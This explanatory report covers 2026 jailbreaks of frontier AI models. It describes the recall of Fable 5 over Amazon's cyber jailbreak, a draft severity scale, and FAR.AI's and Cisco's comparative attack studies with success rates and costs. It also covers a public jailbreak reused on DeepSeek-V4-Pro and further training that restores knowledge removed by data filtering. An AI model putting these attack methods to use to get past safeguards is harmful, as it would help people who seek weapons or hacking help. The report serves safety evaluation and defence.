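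The jailbreak doesn't fully explain the order's scope. The partners using Mythos 5 didn't need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had already lifted the model's cyber safeguards for them. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, any American could have kept using the jailbreak. Perhaps the government wanted to keep the model's abilities out of foreign hands more generally, or perhaps export controls were the fastest legal tool it had. The public record doesn't establish the government's reason.

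Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but that this order didn't meet that standard. It also argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, nearly all new releases across the industry would stop. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote "Well this is nuts" when introducing the statement on his blog.

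Anthropic's point about the industry is strong. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to December 2025, so few if any models could meet a standard that forbade even narrow jailbreaks. But a government could reasonably be stricter with more capable models, and Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model.

### What the safeguards were meant to block

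The jailbreak's severity depends partly on what Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. After the model returned, Anthropic published detailed examples for its four classes of cyber request.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block all until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
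| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals do high-risk tasks as part of their daily work, and whether such a task is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't verify. Fraud, cheating in games and theft of cryptocurrency are outside the scope of these classifiers, so even a universal cyber jailbreak wouldn't necessarily unlock them.

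The line between the two dual-use classes moves over time because it depends on what other models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find one month may be one that several competitors can find a few months later, and searching for it then becomes low-risk. The line is also hard to apply in advance, because a request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the flaws are obvious or very hard to find.

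Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through its safety margin, which also limits what a jailbreak can reach. Suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 70. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 25 points gets a ransomware request through by cutting its score from 90 to 65. With a threshold of 30, the classifier still blocks that request, and the jailbreak works only for requests that originally scored between 30 and 55, such as a routine search for flaws. However, the lower threshold also blocks ordinary requests that score between 30 and 70, most of them harmless, and a jailbreak that lowered scores by 65 points would still get the ransomware request through.

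Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company says Amazon's jailbreak stayed within this margin and reached only routine defensive work.

### How minor was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's best evidence comes from testing less capable models on the same material. Several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested on this could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for these tasks.

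Amazon's example doesn't show that the jailbreak would have been harmless on other tasks, because a task that every model can do doesn't measure how much more the strongest one could do. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look equally capable on that example, but Fable 5's underlying model succeeded ten times as often on the Firefox test. Trying the jailbreak on a program whose flaws weaker models miss would be more informative. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't report such an experiment.

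The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account. The company puts exploit writing in the high-risk class, well outside the safety margin, and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Demonstrating an exploit for a simple flaw can be a normal part of defence, because it proves that the flaw needs fixing, so "routine" may still be a fair description. If so, the boundary between the classes is less clear than the published list suggests. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order described "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention exploit code.

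Anthropic's more general claim on 30 June, that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, is harder to accept. It had already published AISI's finding that one method got answers about exploiting flaws and sometimes led to several malicious actions in a row. Anthropic doesn't explain this, but it may have been counting only reports made after the launch, or have concluded that the answers AISI got were of little use to an attacker.

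The government doesn't seem to have published a technical case for treating the jailbreak as serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* relies on Anthropic for its account of Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". So far, Anthropic is the only source for this claim. Public confirmation from CAISI would carry a lot of weight because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

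Anthropic is probably right that Amazon's specific findings gave attackers nothing new. It is still unknown how much the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on harder targets.

### The new classifier and its cost

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak, also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud business, AWS. AWS said in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that it was excited to offer the model again.

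During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure applies only to a known attack, as does the 0% that OpenAI reported after its fixes to GPT-5.6. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

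When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the flaws in Amazon's report without a jailbreak. So the classifier hardly changes what an attacker can learn about those flaws. It is useful mainly if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't rule that out.

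The extra protection inconveniences ordinary users because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. At launch, it said that all of Fable 5's classifiers together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but such an average does not show the large differences between, say, a novelist and a security engineer.

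Outside tests give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce Fable 5's usefulness in the affected subjects, although they don't separate the cyber safeguards from the others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a version of the GPQA science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. If Fable 5 would have done equally well on the blocked questions, its safeguards blocked about 40% of the test. Most of these blocks presumably came from the biology and chemistry classifiers. The lower score exaggerates the loss for most users, because Opus 4.8 answers their blocked questions.

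Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, included those replacement answers. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, which suggests that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Software companies have a common system for scoring flaws in programs, but AI developers and governments had none for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. It covers only cyber misuse and has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

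Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same method works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public method gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

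The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding the scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying factors. Assessors can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic stops the assessment at CJS-0 whenever the capability gain is zero. Otherwise, a simple sum would give a high score to a public, broad and easy jailbreak even if its answers were useless. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Today it would score zero for the same answer, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

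Suppose a researcher gets a model to write working exploits for many kinds of web software, which makes the jailbreak's breadth high. Professional attackers could write the exploits without help, but the model saves them days of work, so capability gain is fairly high. The method scores low on ease because it needs an expert in AI models and dozens of attempts per exploit. Discoverability stays at zero because the researcher tells only the developer. The jailbreak would probably end up near the middle of the scale. If someone then posts an automated version online, the scores for ease and discoverability rise sharply and the jailbreak could become critical, even though the model's answers are no more dangerous than before.

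By Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. This shows a weakness of the draft, because the score depends on what the person reporting a jailbreak chose to demonstrate. A cautious researcher who stops at easy flaws may get a zero for a method that would also work on hard ones. It is sensible to put capability gain first, but Anthropic had also just based its case against the government on that point. An assessor without a stake in the result should probably test the method on harder tasks before accepting a zero.

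### Claims of universal jailbreaks

The red-teamer known as Pliny publicly claimed universal jailbreaks of Fable models in June and July 2026. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) covered the June claim, reporting that a security researcher had bypassed Fable 5's filters within 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. The article appeared about 11 hours before the government's order, but Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report.

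If a single method produced both kinds of answer, it worked in two risk categories, which is more than most definitions of a universal jailbreak require. But Pliny's claims are poorly documented. Nobody seems to have published results for one unchanged method on a fixed list of requests, or compared the answers with the unprotected model's. Such claims about Fable 5 are unusually hard to check from examples alone, because an alarming answer may have come from Opus 4.8 after a block. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but a screenshot may leave out the notice.

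Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Pliny by name. On 12 June it said the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings, and on 30 June it said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These statements don't rule out a method that Pliny never gave to the company. AISI's experience suggests how both sides could be right. Its experts got answers to single questions within hours but couldn't reliably complete long attacks after days of work. Pliny may have achieved something similar and called it universal, while Anthropic reserves the word for jailbreaks that do more.

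### What Anthropic allows in later models

In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that users could now use it to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Fable 5.1, released in September, also allows this. So within three months of the suspension, any user could openly ask a more capable model for much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code.

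Fable 5.1 is also better at hacking than Fable 5. Without safeguards, it wrote working exploits in 98% of the Firefox trials. Anthropic therefore chose a wider safety margin, but reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, partly because the rules are more permissive. Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless coding work than Opus 5.

Three outside organisations attacked the new safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. In Anthropic's own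 tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

The sessions with a second model show a limit of testing one system at a time, since the safeguards on Fable 5.1 can't control what another model does with its answers. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it doesn't report a test of this.

In the September system card, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is weaker than its claim in June that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak for Fable 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, but also easy to find and use, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak that a red team developed over weeks and kept secret might not qualify. The card's account of attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber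 safeguards doesn't include a test by AISI, whose red-teamers were still trying to extend their jailbreak of Fable 5 when Fable 5 came out.

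## FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models

The tests described so far don't allow a good comparison between companies, because different people attacked each system with different methods. In July 2026, about two weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against it and three competitors: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini but none for Claude or GPT.

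### The requests and the attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five risk categories. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked, and half are less technical but openly malicious. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write most of them. Two outside specialists then checked whether each technical request made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where industry uses many of the same materials and procedures as weapons makers.

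FAR.AI also put each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 answered none of the 360 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. None of the requests they answered was openly malicious. With a jailbreak, openly malicious requests were barely harder to get answered than technical ones, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave.

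The attacks draw on 67 known methods, most of which FAR.AI found in public sources and adapted. These methods allow more than 100 million different attacks. FAR.AI tried 1,000 picked at random and 500 designed by one experienced red-teamer. The red-teamer didn't tailor them to any particular model or category, so a more focused attacker would probably have done better.

Running all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. For each model and category, an attack first had to get at least 4 of 8 requests answered, then at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally at least 54 of the full 72. This screening rarely discards a good attack by chance. An attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage and is almost certain to pass the second.

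FAR.AI tested all four models under nearly the same conditions. It tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a lower limit on answer length, which may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers. In the first stage, it ran Fable 5 and Sol at a lower reasoning setting than Grok and Gemini. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have helped the attacks on Fable 5 and Sol.

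Grading errors are a bigger concern. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. The figure was 28.5% before the team reviewed the cases where people and graders disagreed. Because the team reviewed only those cases, the review could raise the graders' measured accuracy but not lower it.

According to the final labels, the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss a successful jailbreak of either model. Timm and colleagues conclude that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models, but their evidence on missed jailbreaks comes only from Gemini and the older Grok 4.3. Their ranking is still very likely right, because the graders would have had to miss nearly every successful attack on Claude and GPT to hide a weakness as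 large as Grok's.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 if one exists | Over $14,000 if one exists |

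Random search found a universal jailbreak about once in 16 tries for Grok and once in 56 for Gemini. Of the expert's attacks, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks. The expert's list was half as long as the random one, so the success rate rose even more, about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Random attacks worked 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, but the expert's attacks worked only 1.7 times as often on Grok.

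The random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in almost the same categories (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and category), so the expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness. But the expert's jailbreaks were more likely to work in three or more categories, while most random jailbreaks worked in only one.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, so FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks was only about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Someone who already had the expert's list would need to spend much less.

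FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what a $58 attack on Grok can do. It says the attack extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one category, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology.

FAR.AI had also tested the previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either, so both companies' safeguards had reached this level before their newest releases. The level is not very high by the standards of expert red teaming, since AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

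### From zero jailbreaks to a minimum cost

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common universal jailbreaks are. Suppose a share *p* of the attacks in FAR.AI's collection would work. The chance that 1,000 random picks all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* were 1%, that would happen only about once in 23,000 searches, so a share that large is very unlikely. If *p* were 0.1%, it would happen 37% of the time, so FAR.AI could easily have missed them. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes the chance 5%:

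(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. If at most 3 attacks in 1,000 work, someone choosing at random needs at least 333 tries on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of each try gives a minimum expected cost, which FAR.AI puts at $14,200. This implies a cost of about $43 per attack.

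This is much more than FAR.AI spent per attack on Grok (about $4) or Gemini ($5), probably because FAR.AI dropped most attacks after a few cheap prompts, whereas the $14,200 seems to assume a full test of each attack on about 100 requests. FAR.AI gives the same minimum whether or not the attacker screens attacks first. It also uses that minimum for every model, although the companies charge different prices.

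FAR.AI's reported cost difference of more than a hundredfold therefore depends partly on how it calculates costs. Comparing the number of tries is fairer. With random attacks, a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT takes at least 21 times as many tries as one for Grok, and at least 6 times as many as one for Gemini. FAR.AI's own estimates for an attacker who skips screening give similar ratios. These ratios are minimums, and the real differences could be far larger.

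The expert's attacks suggest that Claude and GPT are harder to jailbreak than Grok. None of the 500 attacks worked on Claude or GPT, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate for attacks of this kind is about 0.6%, compared with 77% for Grok. The difference is at least 128-fold and doesn't depend on prices.

The limit still allows for many undiscovered jailbreaks. If 0.3% of 100 million attacks worked, the collection would contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks. An expert who learned from each failure might find one much sooner than someone picking at random. The limit also doesn't apply to attacks outside the collection.

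### Better protection for biology

FAR.AI also estimated what a more careful attacker would spend in each category. This attacker tries one attack at a time on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The estimate corrects for near-duplicates. The table compares these costs with the share of harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak, that each company's system blocked before the model began to answer.

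| Category | Cost for Grok 4.5 | Cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked by Grok 4.5 | Blocked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

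Biology was the only category in which Grok and Gemini did as well as the other two models in this test. It was also the only one in which their systems blocked most harmful requests before they reached the model. The companies evidently know how to build such a filter but hadn't applied it as thoroughly in the other categories.

This kind of filter is not always sufficient or necessary. Grok's system blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its easiest category to jailbreak. OpenAI's system blocked hardly any chemical requests at this stage, but no attack was universal for Sol in chemistry either. Sol's resistance in that category must have come mainly from the model's own refusals or from checks on its answers.

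Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five categories. FAR.AI's test doesn't show how many harmless questions the system would also have blocked. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

The differences among the other four categories are less certain. For Grok, cyber is the most expensive of the four in the table but the cheapest, at $24, under FAR.AI's simpler average. The choice of method can reverse the order of the categories, but it doesn't change the order of the models.

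The graders' errors could also have exaggerated the strength of biological safeguards. The graders missed a third of biological successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. But the same calculation gives 73% for explosives, also below 75%, and FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks in that category for both Grok and Gemini, so the misses are probably concentrated among certain attacks or requests. The high blocking rates are separate evidence that the biological protections are real.

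Grok's safeguards improved in biology between Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, but not in the other four categories. The expert's list contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other categories, FAR.AI found about as many or more on Grok 4.5, and random search found more overall. If the two versions had been equally weak in biology and the ten jailbreaks were unrelated, the chance of finding all ten on the older one would be about 0.1%. But the ten may be variations on one or two ideas, in which case a single fix could have stopped them all.

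### The minimum standard and the developers' replies

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. A model meets it if no known or easily found attack from the collection can reliably get detailed help with weapons or hacking. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure. Failing it means the developer hasn't stopped attacks that competitors already stop with publicly described defences.

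FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including checks on the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, the prompt and the answer. Gleave would start with the reasoning, because even a jailbroken model tends to write down the harmful thing it is about to do. He is more cautious about probes, which may fail when the main model does because they read its internal activity. Anthropic found that a probe and a separate classifier made different mistakes, which is consistent with his concern because a probe can err independently of the classifier and still fail along with the model.

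The standard may favor OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI had already attacked ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI and tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so both companies had a chance to fix weaknesses that its methods exposed. Those fixes also protect against real attackers, but the companies might do worse against a group whose methods they hadn't seen.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

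Shah has a point, since FAR.AI doesn't measure how much the answers add to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale puts that factor first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November that also considers a jailbreak's scope and ease of use. Some of Gemini's jailbreaks might score low on such a scale, but this wouldn't explain why the same attacks produced no universal jailbreak on Claude or GPT. Shah's general description of Google's red teaming and layered protections doesn't explain it either.

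FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication. Gleave says that one developer will treat a universal jailbreak as its highest priority, while another will say that fixing it isn't on the roadmap. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

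### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which is its most important omission. Each one needs its own search against the live model, and repeating that for thousands of attacks would have been too expensive. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems in weeks.

The test also used ordinary chat, without tools or long tasks. For cyber misuse, FAR.AI therefore measured whether a model would answer questions about hacking, not whether a jailbroken model could carry out an attack. The dollar figures include only what the company charges for using the model, not the cost of any accounts the attacker loses to bans. Gleave considers bans a weak obstacle at present because people can buy replacement accounts from resellers.

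FAR.AI chose the 75% threshold itself, and a different threshold would have changed how many jailbreaks counted as universal. But the models stayed in the same order when Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with thresholds from 60% to 90%. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first edition, although its *Security Stress Test* (2026) had reported success rates of 98–100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

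A few months earlier, Cisco, which sells AI security products, had tested models against attackers who adapt. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from five companies. They also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request or work towards it gradually.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversations that succeeded |
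| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Across all 15 models, the attack success rate in conversations ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single prompts, so conversations weren't always more effective, and a model's score on one test doesn't reliably predict its score on the other.

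The 88% rate covers many types of content, but it is easy to misread as a result for biological weapons because The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts it in the headline. In the single-prompt tests, the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The article separately reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, which is evidence that none of the three was fully resistant. It doesn't give a success rate for the biological questions or say how useful the answers would have been to someone making a weapon.

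Another difference is that Cisco reports the share of all attacks that succeeded, while FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks. If 100 attackers each try a different approach on a different question and 11 succeed, the success rate is 11%, even if none of the approaches is universal. If 999 attacks always fail and one always works, the success rate is only 0.1%, but anyone who learns the working attack can use it on any question.

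The two studies can therefore both be right, even though Cisco found weaknesses in every model and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in two. They also tested different versions. Cisco's tests included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which are older than the Claude and GPT models FAR.AI tested, and left out the filters that a business might add to its own product. Where the studies overlap, both found that Claude and GPT resisted attacks better than Gemini.

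Grok 4.5 might be even easier to jailbreak at a lower reasoning setting than at the highest one, which FAR.AI used. Cisco found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate in conversations by 44.83 percentage points.

Cisco benefits commercially if customers believe that built-in safeguards aren't enough, so what it counted as a success deserves a close look. Its general conclusion isn't controversial, though. Amy Chang, who leads the company's AI threat research, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user, and OpenAI and Anthropic say something similar about their own models.

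### Newer comparisons

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers released new models and to add a section on open-weight models. It doesn't appear to have announced either by late September 2026. All four companies may have changed or replaced the tested models since the July results.

Newer comparisons include Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), which introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, it penalises a system that blocks everything. One part of the index tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak methods.

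Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models separately. Each score is the chance that a single attack, of one or several turns, succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, scored 5.7% for chemistry and 6.2% for biology, so this test shows no sign of the large gap between the two that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemistry. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 for an even chance of getting a chemical answer from Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 for Astra. Neither score measures whether one method would work across many questions, so Gemini 4 Neon could still have universal jailbreaks like those FAR.AI found in its predecessor.

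## Open-weight models, where safeguards can be removed

The four flagship models FAR.AI compared in July are closed, meaning they run on computers their developers control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own hardware and change it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions benefits including keeping data private, adapting a model to a particular task, and building on a version that the provider can't alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs direct access to a model's parameters.

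The same freedom weakens every layer of safeguards. Classifiers work only if the user's requests pass through them, and someone running a private copy can leave them out. The developer also has no account to ban. Refusal training comes with the downloaded model, but it changes how the model responds without removing its dangerous knowledge. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), existing methods had struggled to make refusals survive more than a few dozen steps of further training meant to remove them. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't repair the copies that people already have.

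These weaknesses help explain why AISI jailbroke an open-weight system so much faster than a well-defended closed one.

### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused every harmful request when FAR.AI asked plainly in May 2026. FAR.AI's red-teamers then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every category, according to *Security Stress Test*. The categories covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and other terrorist activity, and biology was no better defended than the rest.

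| Attack | Attacker's time | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public jailbreak made for the previous model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second attack | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third attack | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak is the most worrying of the three. Someone had posted it on social media as a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek either had not tried to fix this known weakness or had tried and failed. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attack would probably count as universal under all the definitions in the first section.

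FAR.AI ran the whole test through DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could have added classifiers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do on theirs. Nothing on the service stopped the attacks, so the result shows how little DeepSeek protected the version it still controlled. Someone with a downloaded copy has even more ways around the safeguards, and the public jailbreak will keep working on that copy whatever DeepSeek changes on its service.

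Safeguards also barely interfered with UK AISI's tests of the hacking skills of recent open-weight models, although V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

No prompt can make a model reveal something it never learned. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which it first learns. *Deep Ignorance* uses software to search each document for terms on a list, and then a classifier to judge the documents that contain any of them. The classifier should remove instructions for making a pathogen but keep advice to cover one's mouth when coughing, even if that advice mentions pathogens.

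Researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological threats. They then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such attacks as those safeguards, with no significant loss of performance elsewhere. But filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

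Training on 300 million tokens, the attack that the filtered model resisted, would cost roughly $25. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations here. An H100, a widely used AI chip, could do this in about nine hours at 40% of its top speed, and renting one costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. The experiment shows that filtering protects open-weight models much better than the alternatives do, but not whether it would withstand an attacker who spent $1,000.

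AISI's later work on biological models gives more reason for caution. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on the sequences of amino acids in proteins instead of on text. Scientists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' parameters, and some have cited filtering as a reason this is acceptable, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

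Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a sequence, predict the effects of mutations, and work out which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The filtered models did worse on all three tasks for viral proteins but about as well as before for other proteins. The decline in performance grew with model size and was greatest for viruses that infect humans, where a safeguard should have the most effect.

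Further training on the missing virus families restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was only about $80 of H100 time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the filter was moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because defeating the protein filter cost $80, which is more than the language models' attackers would have spent by the estimate above. The attackers in the two studies also needed different data. Many virus sequences are in public databases, whereas practical knowledge about making weapons is harder to collect in bulk.

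Other researchers have also found limits to filtering the training data of biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training could sometimes restore excluded knowledge quickly. Some of that knowledge may not need restoring, since simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect dual-use information that the filter was supposed to remove. A model can apparently infer some of the excluded information from related material in its training data.

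After filtering, an attacker therefore needs more than a clever prompt. They need the missing data, some computing power and enough skill to train a model. These requirements will stop many casual users but are a weak barrier against a competent group. Once one group has restored the knowledge, it can share the retrained model with everyone else.

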